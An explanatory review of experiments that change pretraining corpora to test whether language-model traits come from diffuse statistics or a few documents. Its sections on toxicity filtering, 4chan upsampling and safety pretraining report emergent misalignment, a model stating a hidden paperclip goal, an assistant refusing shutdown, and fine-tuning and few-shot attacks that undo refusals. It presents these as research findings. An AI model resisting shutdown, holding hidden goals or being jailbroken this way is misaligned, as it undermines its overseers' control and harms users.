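# Controlled changes to pretraining data as tests of where language model traits come from

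## What corpus interventions are and what a diffuse prior predicts

A corpus intervention is a deliberate change to one category of a language model's training text, with the rest of the training kept as constant as possible. Researchers make such changes to find out where a model's traits come from. A trait is a stable tendency in the model's outputs, such as toxicity, a political leaning, or choosing the misaligned action (roughly, the one its developers would not want) when a scenario includes one. In a typical experiment, researchers train two models on data that differs only in the amount of toxic forum text, then compare how toxic their outputs are.

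On a common view, a trait is a statistical summary of the whole corpus, and very many documents each contribute a little to it. If that is right, changing more of the corpus should move the trait further. If a small number of unusually influential documents produce the trait instead, a tiny change that includes those documents could move it a lot, while a large change that misses them could have no effect.

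### Training in stages

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model works through a very large body of text, the corpus, and at each position assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters so that the token that did come next gets a higher probability. Over a corpus of T tokens, training pushes down the average loss

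−(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gives to token xₜ after the tokens before it. For any given context, this loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the frequencies in the corpus. Suppose 40% of the passages that open in a certain way go on to a lie. The best possible predictor then gives the lie a probability of 40%. No real model is that predictor, but training pulls every model towards it.

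This kind of prediction takes more than grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. To continue the story plausibly, a model needs some representation of what each of them knows and wants. Marks and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, call such a representation a persona and compare the pretrained model to an author who can write many characters.

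Many developers follow pretraining with midtraining, also known as annealing, a shorter stage on selected or higher-quality text. The result is a base model, which continues text, including a dialogue between a user and an assistant if the text is formatted that way, but only post-training trains it to be an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example conversations. In preference training, it learns to favour the better of two answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and a reward makes them more or less likely in future.

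The training stages differ greatly in size. In *Alignment Pretraining*, a study of how text about AI affects a model's conduct, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens and midtrained them on 50 billion. They then used about 4 billion tokens for supervised fine-tuning and 270,000 pairs of answers for preference training. Around 99% of the training text therefore came before the assistant stage.

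### Why a resemblance does not show a cause

Some odd behaviour of AI assistants seems to come directly from the pretraining corpus. Marks and colleagues began a response for Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, with a private thought about not revealing a secret goal, and let the model finish the sentence. The model gave the goal as making paperclips, a stock example in writing about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training rewarded this particular goal, and infer that the model drew on AI characters from its pretraining text. The inference is reasonable, but the evidence for it is a match between an output and a body of text, and a corpus of trillions of tokens contains a match for nearly any output.

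Comparing existing models does not help much either. Two models with different corpora usually also differ in size, architecture and post-training, and developers often publish little about any of this. If the model trained on more forum posts is ruder, the cause could be the posts or any of the other differences.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that documents can match a trait without reliably causing it. They studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as giving subtly harmful medical advice, makes a model behave badly in unrelated domains. In four open models they looked for features, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to a recognisable idea, and found some that produced misaligned answers when amplified. Amplifying one feature in a well-behaved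 model raised its rate of misaligned answers to 62%, compared with at most 35% from harmful fine-tuning. They then ranked a million web documents by how strongly each one activated these features. The top documents described villains, domination and harmful agency, as one would expect of the source of a wicked persona, but fine-tuning models on them did not reliably produce misalignment. Fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same content did.

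The documents may still have influenced the models. Briefly fine-tuning a finished model on the stories differs from including them in pretraining, and the million documents came from a substitute corpus because the models' developers have not disclosed the real ones. Finding out what the stories did in pretraining requires changing the pretraining corpus and training again.

### Filtering, upsampling, injecting

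Researchers change a corpus in three ways. Filtering is meant to remove a category of text, but in practice it removes whatever a word list or classifier flags, which overlaps with the category but doesn't match it exactly. Upsampling raises a category's share, either by repeating its documents or by adding new ones, often synthetic (written by another language model). Injecting adds a fixed and usually small number of specially written documents to a corpus that otherwise lacks them. Upsampling and injecting both add text, and they differ mostly in how researchers measure the dose. They measure upsampling as a share of tokens or documents and injection as a number of documents, which they can hold constant while the rest of the corpus grows.

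The comparison isolates the effect of the changed documents only if both models have the same architecture, the same number of training tokens, and otherwise identical documents in the same order. Ideally, the researcher also trains several models per condition from different random starting points, because even two runs on identical data differ somewhat.

Researchers who remove documents from a corpus must decide whether to replace them, and with what. Without replacement, the filtered model gets less training than the control. Fresh text keeps the amount of training equal but introduces content that was not in the control's data. Tice and colleagues instead resampled at random from the documents they had kept, so their filtered model trained on 500 billion tokens, of which 453.5 billion were unique. This adds no new subject matter but repeats some text. Adding documents also makes it harder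 to match the control. Tice and colleagues added 5 billion synthetic tokens to the 500 billion, so those models trained 1% longer; swapping the tokens in would have meant removing other text. Machine-written prose may also have effects of its own, whatever its subject. The best guard against that is to train another model on equally synthetic documents with the opposite message, as Tice and colleagues did.

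Even so, their match is imperfect. Adding documents reshuffled the order of the others, and each model took roughly 20,000 hours of computing on a high-end chip, so they could not repeat the runs from other random starting points. A dose curve requires several such models, one for each dose.

### The diffuse-prior account

The diffuse-prior account is more a family of claims than one author's theory. The persona selection model proposed by Marks and colleagues comes close to it. In this model, post-training selects and refines one character, the Assistant, from the many that a base model can already simulate. Because the language model learns early in post-training that the Assistant is an AI, it draws on archetypes of AI behavior in the corpus, many of which, such as HAL 9000 and the Terminator, are bad role models. Marks and colleagues therefore want developers to write stories about AIs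 that behave admirably and add them to the training data. They do not claim that the persona selection model is original, and they are unsure how complete an explanation it is.

Tice and colleagues offer a more exact term, "alignment prior", which means the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model draws from once a prompt has given it a particular role.

Two essays motivated these experiments. One of them, nostalgebraist's *the void* (2025), argues that developers specified the assistant character very thinly, so models fill in the missing traits themselves, partly from what people write about AI. In a reply under the essay, nostalgebraist calls that writing "extremely lopsided" because it describes every way an AI could do harm in imaginative detail but is vague about what a good AI would be like. One commenter, evhub, agrees with nearly all of the essay but doubts that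 talk about future alignment problems has a substantial effect.

The other essay is by Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, from whom Tice and colleagues take the term self-fulfilling misalignment. *Self-Fulfilling Misalignment Data Might Be Poisoning Our AI* (Turner, 2025) warns that a model trained to predict text about powerful AIs with bad goals becomes more likely to adopt bad goals. When a reader worried that this amounted to telling pessimists to keep quiet, Turner replied that self-censorship would be too small to make a difference among trillions of other tokens. His reply fits the diffuse view, in which the whole category of text may matter even though one person's posts have a negligible effect. Because his evidence came from fine-tuning on documents, he also wanted experiments that mix such text into pretraining data. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction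 could be a problem* quotes him calling the phenomenon still "pretty hypothetical".

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds that internal directions for persona traits are already present after 0.22% of the pretraining of OLMo-3, an open model. This gives some indirect support to a diffuse prior, because directions that form so early probably rest on very common features of text. But the paper doesn't establish which data shape these directions, and a model can have a direction that represents a trait without tending to show that trait.

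The persona selection model does not imply that every document contributes only a little. HAL 9000 comes from one series of stories, though thousands of reviews, jokes and essays repeat him. Someone who believes in archetypes could think that the original stories matter enormously, or that the repetition does.

### The few-documents account

On the rival account, a trait comes from a small number of unusually influential documents. Hardly anyone defends this as a general theory. It appears mainly as a hope behind data attribution, the attempt to trace a behaviour to particular training examples. If a few documents cause the behaviour, a developer can delete them and leave the rest alone. A commenter on Turner's essay described the extreme case as one of three possible worlds, in which ordinary human text is very safe to train on but any misalignment text at all is very unsafe. The commenter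 noted that in such a world the publication of *2001: A Space Odyssey* would already have done the damage.

The main evidence on how widely influence spreads comes from Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. An influence function estimates how a model's behaviour would change if its training set contained one more copy of a given document, without the cost of retraining. Take a training set of N documents and give document z a small extra weight ε:

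θ*(ε) = argmin over θ of (1/N) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters and L for the loss on a document. The influence of z on some measured behaviour f, such as the probability of a particular answer, is the rate at which f changes as ε moves away from zero:

I(z) = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

The last factor gives the direction in which the document moves the parameters. H, the matrix of second derivatives of the training objective, measures how strongly the rest of the corpus constrains them, and ∇f converts the resulting parameter change into a change in behaviour. Adding one extra copy of the document corresponds to ε = 1/N.

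Grosse and colleagues applied an approximation of this formula to models of up to 52 billion parameters. One behaviour they studied was an assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For a model of 810 million parameters, the most influential passages merely shared strings such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer; one of them concerned Anglican bishops in colonial America. For the largest model, the top passage was science fiction in which a ship's computer named Hal pleads with the crew to stay. Turner cites this passage in his essay. A commenter objected that he had left out the second most influential passage, about a man close to death in a desert, and that it suggests a model can learn self-preservation without any fictional AIs. The objection is fair, since both passages express a wish to go on living but only the first involves a machine.

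Across many such queries, Grosse and colleagues found that influence has a heavy-tailed distribution. A few sequences have far more influence than the typical one, and the tail roughly follows a power law. They also found that influence is spread over many sequences rather than a handful. These findings are compatible because heavy-tailed distributions differ widely in how concentrated they are. In a Pareto distribution, the standard power law, the top 1% of documents account for 10% of the total influence if the exponent is 2 and about two thirds if it is 1.1. In a corpus of a billion documents, that top 1% is still ten million documents.

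The result somewhat favours the diffuse view, but it cannot settle much by itself. Grosse and colleagues searched only a fraction of the corpus and traced influence through only some of the model's layers. They studied pretrained models, but the answer about shutdown came from a fine-tuned assistant. They also warn that influence functions for neural networks poorly match the effects of actual retraining, which are what is at issue here.

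### Five predictions

If the diffuse-prior account is right, no single document can move a trait by more than some tiny amount δ. Then k documents cannot move it by more than kδ, so the trait should shift gradually as the dose increases, and a small dose cannot produce a jump. The dose curve need not be a straight line.

The diffuse-prior account also predicts that no small set of documents can be decisive. Planting a few hundred documents should have no measurable effect on the trait, and neither should deleting the few hundred most influential ones. This prediction follows almost directly from the account's definition, so its failure would damage the account more than the failure of any other prediction.

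The shift should also depend on the category's share of the corpus, not on the number of documents. If the same thousand documents are put into a corpus twice the size, their effect should roughly halve. This follows from the influence formula, in which k extra documents with an average influence of Ī change the behaviour by about (k/N)·Ī, as long as k is small. This prediction is also strict, provided that "overall statistics" means proportions and that both corpora are big enough for the model to learn them. Tice and colleagues list as an open question whether a fixed quantity of data is instead enough, however large the corpus.

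The prediction that adding and removing text should have equal and opposite effects is weaker. In the influence formula, removing a document is the same as adding one with the sign reversed, but Grosse and colleagues note that this symmetry is a property of the first-order approximation. It requires changes small enough that their effects are approximately linear. It also requires the added and removed text to be of the same kind, but researchers usually filter pages written by people and add pages written by machines. Filtering out an entire topic removes knowledge (which facts the model can state) along with propensity (what it tends to do), while adding documents on a topic the model already knows well may change only propensity.

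The remaining prediction, that the order of the data matters little, needs the strongest assumption, which is that training amounts to fitting all the documents at once. The training objective is a sum over documents, so it is the same in any order. But real pretraining stops well short of an optimum and changes the size of its parameter updates along the way, so order could matter. Some people who accept the persona view also doubt that order is irrelevant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), which builds on the persona selection model, puts the desired assistant into the corpus from the first token because values learned at the start of training may persist more strongly than values learned at the end. A large order effect would therefore refute the simplest version of the account but leave open whether influence spreads over many documents.

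### A share of what?

The prediction about shares depends on the total they are measured against. In an invented corpus of 500 billion tokens, 10 billion describe how AI systems act, with the AI behaving badly in 4 billion and well in 6 billion. The table shows how some possible interventions would change these numbers, with unrelated text replacing whatever is removed.

| Intervention (invented figures) | AI text | Bad AI text | Bad share of AI text | Bad share of whole corpus |
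|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10B | 4B | 40% | 0.80% |
| Add 5B good tokens | 15B | 4B | 27% | 0.79% |
| Add 5B bad tokens | 15B | 9B | 60% | 1.78% |
| Remove the 4B bad tokens | 6B | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Remove all AI text | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0% |

Each of the two additions changes about 1% of the corpus, but has a much larger effect on the balance of good and bad text about AI. Within that text, the 5 billion good tokens cut the bad share by a third, and the 5 billion bad tokens raise it by half. Under the diffuse-prior account, either addition could therefore have more than a negligible effect, and a large shift in behaviour would not prove that a few documents can dominate.

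The training objective is a reason to take seriously the share of AI text in which AIs behave badly. A model learns what tends to follow a given context. When a prompt describes the model as an AI assistant, how often AIs behave badly in passages about AIs should matter most, and recipes and football reports should hardly matter. The advocates' wording also supports looking at this share. Tice and colleagues define their prior for a model in a particular role, and nostalgebraist's complaint about lopsided writing concerns the balance within writing about AI, however little of the web that is.

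The table also shows how the mirror prediction can fail even when influence is perfectly diffuse. Adding 5 billion tokens lowers the bad share by 13 points or raises it by 20, depending on their content, because the starting split is uneven. Removing all the AI text leaves no share to compute. The model's idea of an AI assistant must then come from something else, and the account does not predict the result unless that source is known.

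It is hard to say where the context ends. Marks and colleagues describe internal features for chatbots and video-game characters that are active during ordinary conversations with an assistant, and they report that assistants sometimes write "our ancestors" as if the assistants were human. The relevant context may therefore include human professionals who give advice. If the invented corpus held another 90 billion tokens of that sort, 9 billion of them bad, the bad share would start at 13%, and 5 billion good tokens about AI would lower it only to 12.4%. A large effect from those 5 billion tokens would fit the diffuse-prior account if the context is narrow but count against it if the context is wide, so researchers have to choose the context before running the experiment.

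## Removing and adding toxic text

Toxicity suits corpus interventions because a classifier can score the training documents and the model's outputs on the same scale. The main experiments all use the Perspective API, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit. It scores a text from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be toxic, meaning profane, insulting, threatening or hostile to an identity group. Its developers trained it on comments from online forums, and it wrongly flags some neutral text. When researchers use it both to filter a corpus and to grade the resulting model, their result partly shows how well the model avoids text that Perspective flags, including the neutral text.

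### Filtering at five thresholds

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of two public corpora. C4 is a cleaned crawl of the web, and the Pile combines 22 sources ranging from books to computer code. For the toxicity experiments, they removed every document with a Perspective score above one of five thresholds, from 0.95 down to 0.3. In a separate run, they removed every document containing a word from a list of obscenities.

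They measured toxic generation with three sets of prompts. Two sets, one with toxic openings and one without, came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web excerpts. For each excerpt they sampled 25 continuations and checked whether any scored 0.5 or more for toxicity. The third set had short prompts about gender, race and religion, for which they recorded the share of toxic continuations. To measure how well the models identify toxic text, they also fine-tuned each model on labelled examples and computed the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the model ranks a random toxic text above a random harmless one.

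The table gives the average percentage change in each measure relative to the unfiltered corpus.

| Documents removed | C4 kept | C4 toxic generation | C4 identification | Pile kept | Pile toxic generation | Pile identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.95 | 97.7% | 0.0 | −0.7 | 99.1% | −1.9 | −0.5 |
| Score above 0.9 | 94.9% | −9.0 | −0.9 | 97.4% | −9.2 | −0.9 |
| Score above 0.7 | 85.8% | −23.8 | −1.6 | 90.8% | −18.1 | −1.0 |
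| Score above 0.5 | 75.8% | −35.0 | −1.8 | 80.7% | −26.7 | −1.6 |
| Score above 0.3 | 60.8% | −52.1 | −5.2 | 60.1% | −31.1 | −2.7 |
| Any listed obscenity | 78.6% | −25.6 | −1.8 | 70.7% | −28.0 | −1.6 |

These results roughly fit the diffuse-prior account. Toxic generation falls gradually as the filter removes more text. The strongest evidence is in the first row, where removing the 2.3% of C4 with the highest Perspective toxicity scores had no measurable effect on toxic generation. Most of the reduction came from removing documents with lower scores. If a small set of flagrantly toxic pages produced the trait, removing them should have had the largest effect.

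A weaker version of the few-documents account is still possible, because the documents with the highest toxicity scores may not be the most influential ones. A Perspective score estimates how likely a text is to be toxic, and a page can be obviously toxic without having much effect on the model. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) instead selects training text by its estimated influence. It reports that standard influence functions, which Grosse and colleagues used, are ineffective at finding harmful training records. An adapted version that scores individual tokens works better, and suppressing the tokens it selects cuts toxicity up to tenfold, much more than any filter in the table. But the method also adds a learning objective that works against those tokens, so the result does not show what deleting them would have done.

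The share of text removed does not by itself predict how much toxic generation falls. The strictest filter removed about 40% of both corpora, but toxic generation fell by 52% on C4 and only 31% on the Pile. The reduction was smaller on the Pile for all three sets of prompts. Among the toxic prompts, for example, the proportion with at least one toxic continuation fell from 84.6% to 55.0% on C4 but only from 88.9% to 78.5% on the Pile. Similarly, the obscenity list removed more of C4 than the 0.7 threshold did (21% against 14%) for about the same benefit.

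Longpre and colleagues list these percentages as shares of the data, without specifying whether they mean documents or tokens. They also found that highly toxic documents are about 2.5 times as long as others in C4 and 3.5 times as long in the Pile. If the percentages refer to documents, the filters removed a considerably larger share of the tokens.

The shape of the curve also depends on the measure. A prompt with a 4% chance of a toxic continuation already has a 64% chance of at least one in 25, so the measure has little room to change for prompts that often lead to toxic text. If all the toxic prompts were alike and the samples independent, the fall from 84.6% to 55.0% on C4 would mean that the chance per continuation fell from 7.2% to 3.1%, a relative drop of 56%, compared with 35% in the reported figures.

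Longpre and colleagues list a single number of training steps for all models of this size, so the filtered models probably trained for as long as the controls and repeated the remaining text more often. They trained 28 models across many conditions, or roughly one per condition, so small differences between neighbouring rows are weak evidence. A steady fall across five thresholds and two corpora, however, is hard to attribute to chance.

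Pretraining on heavily filtered C4 reduced models' ability to identify toxic text as well as their tendency to produce it. The loss of identification ability was smaller, but it remained after every model was fine-tuned for 10,000 steps on labelled toxic text. It was concentrated in DynaHate, a dataset that people wrote to fool classifiers. In DynaHate's hardest round, the area under the curve fell from 84.2% to 75.6%, while on Toxigen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups, it fell only from 91.1% to 90.2%.

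### Quality filters and the toxic share

Longpre and colleagues ran another series with a quality filter based on a classifier that Google had built for its own language models. The classifier gives better scores to text resembling Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. Removing the worst-scoring text from C4 raised toxic generation by 7.3% with 91% of the data kept, 10.4% with 84%, 11.1% with 73% and 9.6% with 46%. It also improved identification of toxic text by up to 1.8%. Removing the best-scoring 27% instead also raised toxic generation, by 9.7%.

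A simple version of the diffuse-prior account has trouble explaining this. If a model's toxicity depends on the toxic share of the corpus, a quality filter should matter only as far as it changes that share. Longpre and colleagues found little difference in toxicity between high-quality and low-quality documents, so the share should have stayed about the same. A correlation between quality and toxicity wouldn't explain the result either, because the two opposite filters would then change the model's toxicity in opposite directions.

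Toxic generation rose by nearly the same amount whether the filter dropped 9% of the data or 54%. Toxic text may be most common in the middle of the quality range, in which case both filters would concentrate it, but this doesn't fit the similar increases well. If none of the removed text were toxic, dropping 9% of the data would raise the toxic share by about a tenth, and dropping 54% would more than double it.

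Some of the increase may be noise. Longpre and colleagues report two rates of toxic continuations to the identity prompts for unfiltered C4, 3.9% in the toxicity series and 3.4% in the quality series. If the quality comparisons used the 3.9% baseline, the increases would shrink to between 3% and 6%. The direction of the effect looks somewhat more certain, since all five quality-filtered models did worse than the baseline on non-toxic prompts, by 5% to 10%, though all five comparisons depend on the same baseline.

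Longpre and colleagues also trained models on the Pile with one category of text missing, and the results support the same conclusion. Removing books reduced toxic generation by 6.2%, as one would expect, because books contain more profanity and sexual content than any other source in the Pile. Removing Wikipedia, which is only 2% of the data, increased it by 4.2%. Removing academic papers, which are 13% of the data, reduced it by 1.2%, even though they are hardly ever toxic and removing them must have raised the toxic share of the corpus far more than removing Wikipedia did.

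The share of toxic text among documents on the same subjects as the prompts could explain these results better than its share of the whole corpus. The test prompts are web excerpts and sentences about gender, race and religion. Wikipedia has much calm prose on these subjects and physics papers have almost none, so only removing Wikipedia would change how a model predicts such a prompt will continue. However, this explanation came after the results, and the 4.2% figure comes from one model.

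An inverse toxicity filter gives cleaner evidence that harmless text counts. Longpre and colleagues removed the least toxic 8% of C4, everything with a Perspective score below 0.06, and kept every toxic document. Toxic generation rose by 15.6%, and this model was the best of all at identifying toxicity. The absolute number of toxic documents had not changed, only their share. (If the model trained for the usual number of steps, it also saw each toxic document slightly more often, so this is not a perfect test of share against number.)

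### Adding posts from 4chan

Filters remove text of uneven toxicity, so it is hard to measure how much toxicity they have taken out. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided much of this problem by adding toxic text in measured amounts. They used C4 as clean text and took toxic text from the "politically incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan, where racist and sexist abuse is routine. They kept the clean text constant and varied the number of 4chan posts, which made up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the corpus. At each level they trained two models from different random starting points, using the architecture of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters.

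The base models became more toxic as the dose of toxic text rose from 0% to 20%, as the diffuse-prior account predicts. Li and colleagues scored continuations with Perspective on a scale from 0 to 100. Between doses of 0% and 10%, the average score rose from 41.4 to 49.5 on Toxigen prompts and from 31.2 to 46.1 on RealToxicityPrompts.

Li and colleagues then tried to make the models less toxic, and the models' ranking by toxicity changed. Their main method was inference-time intervention, a form of activation steering. For every attention head (one of the many small components that move information between positions in the text), they trained a probe, a simple linear classifier trained to distinguish toxic from harmless text using only that head's activity. They picked the 30 heads with the most accurate probes. While the model generated text, they pushed the activity of those heads in the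 non-toxic direction, at one of three strengths, without changing the model's parameters.

At all three steering strengths, toxicity after steering fell as the share of 4chan data rose to 10%, then increased at higher shares but stayed below that of the steered model trained without 4chan. The next table compares the models with 0% and 10% 4chan data. It also includes results for a plain instruction to be respectful, and the loss on ordinary web text, which measures damage to the model (lower is better).

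| Method | 0%: Toxigen | 0%: RealToxicityPrompts | 0%: loss | 10%: Toxigen | 10%: RealToxicityPrompts | 10%: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Instruction | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

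The 10% model is less toxic than the clean model in every row except the first, but steering at a given strength also damages it more. Its score of 2.6 under strong steering comes with a loss of 3.23, so it predicts ordinary text far worse than before. It is fairer to compare the models at similar losses, such as the 10% model under medium steering (2.85) and the clean model under strong steering (2.88). There, the 10% model is much less toxic on Toxigen, 8.2 against 19.8, and slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts, 14.3 against 13.3. Its advantage is clearer under gentler steering. With weak steering, it is less toxic on both sets than the clean model with medium steering, and it has a lower loss.

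Steering is a laboratory technique, so the results after ordinary post-training matter more for assistants. Li and colleagues applied supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference training.

| 4chan dose | Fine-tuning: Toxigen | Fine-tuning: RealToxicityPrompts | DPO: Toxigen | DPO: RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 | 28.0 | 38.9 | 29.7 |
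| 5% | 38.4 | 26.2 | 33.9 | 19.9 |
| 10% | 37.6 | 25.8 | 27.5 | 13.0 |
| 15% | 37.5 | 25.8 | 26.9 | 13.2 |
| 20% | 38.2 | 26.4 | 29.3 | 16.0 |

After DPO, toxicity falls steeply as the dose rises to 10%, stays level to 15% and rises a little at 20%. The fall is 12 points on Toxigen and 17 on RealToxicityPrompts. The rise at the end is only about 3 points on each, which is weak evidence with two models per dose. After supervised fine-tuning, the curve has the same shape but is nearly flat.

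The effect of pretraining data on a trait can reverse after post-training. As the share of 4chan data rises to 10%, the base model becomes more toxic, but the preference-trained model becomes less toxic. Testing only the base models or only the finished models would miss this reversal and could lead to the wrong conclusion about how toxic forum posts affect toxicity.

DPO lowered the clean model's Toxigen score by less than 3 points and the 10% model's by 22. The corpus affected both where the trait started and how far post-training could move it, so one cannot predict a finished model's traits from its corpus by assuming that post-training subtracts a fixed amount. This doesn't refute the diffuse-prior account, which is about what a base model takes from its corpus.

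### Why toxic data might make toxicity easier to remove

Li and colleagues propose that a model trained on more toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, so that later methods can suppress it without disturbing much else. Their argument starts from superposition. A network usually has to represent more features than its internal activity has dimensions, so the features' directions cannot all be at right angles to each other, and some must overlap.

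The overlap matters for steering. Suppose that h is the model's internal activity, v is the direction for toxicity and u is the direction for some unrelated feature, where u and v have length 1. Steering by an amount α replaces h with h − αv. The strength of the unrelated feature, which was u·h, becomes

u·(h − αv) = u·h − α(u·v)

If the directions are at right angles, u·v is zero and the unrelated feature stays as it was. If u·v is 0.8, the unrelated feature moves by 80% as much as toxicity does. Li and colleagues therefore define the entanglement of a feature as its largest overlap with any other feature:

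Eᵢ = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ·vⱼ|

The absolute value is there because a direction pointing exactly the opposite way is just as entangled.

They tested how entanglement depends on the amount of data in a toy model. The training text came from three cyclic Markov chains, simple random processes in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. The chains shared the same four symbols but followed different rules, which gave twelve features in all. The model was a small transformer with four layers and only four dimensions to hold them. A general result called the Welch bound says how well any network could do here. With N features in M dimensions, the largest overlap is at least

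√((N − M) / ((N − 1)M))

which for N = 12 and M = 4 is 0.43.

Li and colleagues then made one chain rarer than the others and varied how much data it contributed, training ten models on each mixture. Features of the well-represented chains had an entanglement of about 0.8. Features of the rare chain were more entangled when it contributed little data, but their entanglement fell towards 0.8 as its data increased. By analogy, C4 contains so little toxic text that a model trained only on C4 has a representation of toxicity that overlaps heavily with its representations of other things.

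For the larger models, Li and colleagues used probe accuracy instead. They took 8,960 human-labelled Toxigen texts, trained a probe for each attention head on four fifths of them and tested it on the rest. Average accuracy was roughly 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points higher in the model with 25% 4chan than in the model with none. The 25% model also had more heads with very high accuracy, which can matter more than the average because steering changes only the 30 best heads.

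The evidence for the mechanism is suggestive but has gaps. High probe accuracy does not establish low entanglement, since a classifier may easily find toxicity along a direction that still overlaps with other features. If toxicity were less entangled in the 10% model, steering should also have smaller side effects there, but strong steering raised its loss by 0.61, compared with 0.28 for the clean model. This comparison is not decisive either, because a given steering strength may not push both models equally. The mechanism also does not explain why the curve turns upwards. In the toy model, entanglement falls towards a floor and nothing would make it rise again, and the probe comparison covers only 0% and 25%, although steering worked best at 10%.

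The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues could also explain the results. A base model trained on a lot of 4chan text can simulate an abusive poster as a distinct character, which may make it easier for preference training to move the model away from that character. The experiment does not distinguish this explanation from the one about entanglement, and the two may describe the same thing at different levels.

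A more basic problem is that the models did not train on the same amount of text. Because Li and colleagues kept the clean text constant, the total grew from 20.1 billion tokens to 25.7 billion as they added posts. The model with the most 4chan trained on 28% more text than the clean one. For models this small, with so little training, 28% more data could improve their representations of many things. (The totals also imply that 4chan made up about 22% of the tokens at the dose labelled 25%, so the labels are approximate at best.)

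Li and colleagues compared models at equal numbers of training tokens only on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Accuracy ranged from 31.2% to 32.8%, where guessing would give 25%. The extra text therefore probably did not make the models more capable in general, but they did not compare toxicity after steering or DPO in this way. Replacing the 4chan posts with the same number of tokens from C4 would show how much of the effect comes from longer training. Replacing them with posts from a polite forum would be more informative, because 4chan posts, unlike C4, are informal conversation, which might itself help a model learn from post-training.

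The confound is less serious for the base models. There is no obvious reason why more training on clean text would make a model more toxic, so the rise in toxicity with dose very probably comes from the posts.

### Rewriting harmful text instead of removing it

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) also found that a model trained only on safe text can be worse off after post-training. They measured the proportion of harmful requests with which a model complies, rather than toxicity. Their models had 1.7 billion parameters. To build the corpora, they scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 with two classifiers and took the higher score, because they preferred to flag too much rather than too little.

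All the models went through supervised fine-tuning that included examples of refusals, after which they complied with almost no harmful requests. Maini and colleagues then fine-tuned them further on school mathematics problems. Training on such problems is harmless in itself but tends to weaken refusals. Afterwards, the model pretrained on unfiltered data complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, while the model pretrained only on pages with a score of 0 complied with 43.8%.

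From there, Maini and colleagues put the harmful material back in altered form, one kind at a time:

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests complied with |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Also rewritten pages with scores of 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| Also refusals based on pages with scores of 4 and 5 | 25.1% |
| Also moral education texts | 20.0% |

The rewriting keeps the information in a page but adds context. For example, an online image gallery page showing a postcard of a lynching becomes a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what lynchings were. The refusals are dialogues in which someone asks for something harmful and is politely refused, with a reason. The moral education texts are those dialogues rewritten as articles. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) applies the same idea to the 4chan board that Li and colleagues used. A language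 model rewrites the posts to remove the abuse while keeping any useful facts.

Maini and colleagues explain the increase from 38.8% to 43.8% by saying that the model was not exposed to unsafe patterns and so could not learn how to respond to them. Li and colleagues make a similar argument, but the evidence here is weaker. It is a single 5-point increase rather than a series of measurements at different amounts of harmful text, and keeping only the safest pages also changes which subjects the model reads about. We can learn little about the effect of the share of harmful text from the later improvements. Each kind of text was added to the previous ones, so their separate effects are unknown, and the refusal dialogues teach the measured behaviour directly. Adding these dialogues is closer to moving part of post-training into pretraining than to changing a category of ordinary text.

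Exposure to a topic also does not seem strictly necessary for a model to learn to refuse questions about it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that models trained on data with individual medical tokens removed learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered models did, while models trained on data with whole documents removed learned to do this poorly. The amount of other text a filter removes along with its target may matter as much as whether the model has seen the target.

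*Deep Ignorance* (2025), which mainly studies hazardous biology, also re-tests Maini and colleagues' baseline and filtered models under attack. The attackers fine-tuned the models on 3,900 pairs of harmful requests and compliant answers, for five passes through the data. On average, the filtered model and its variants were only slightly more resistant than the baseline. They were particularly vulnerable to few-shot attacks, which begin the prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests.

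This limits what the original results show but doesn't contradict them, because training on harmful answers is a much harsher test than training on mathematics. Pretraining on altered text made refusals last longer under harmless fine-tuning, but a few thousand examples were enough to produce the unwanted behaviour in a model whose pretraining data contained little of it. *Deep Ignorance* treats the result as support for the hypothesis that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for propensities.

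### Larger models

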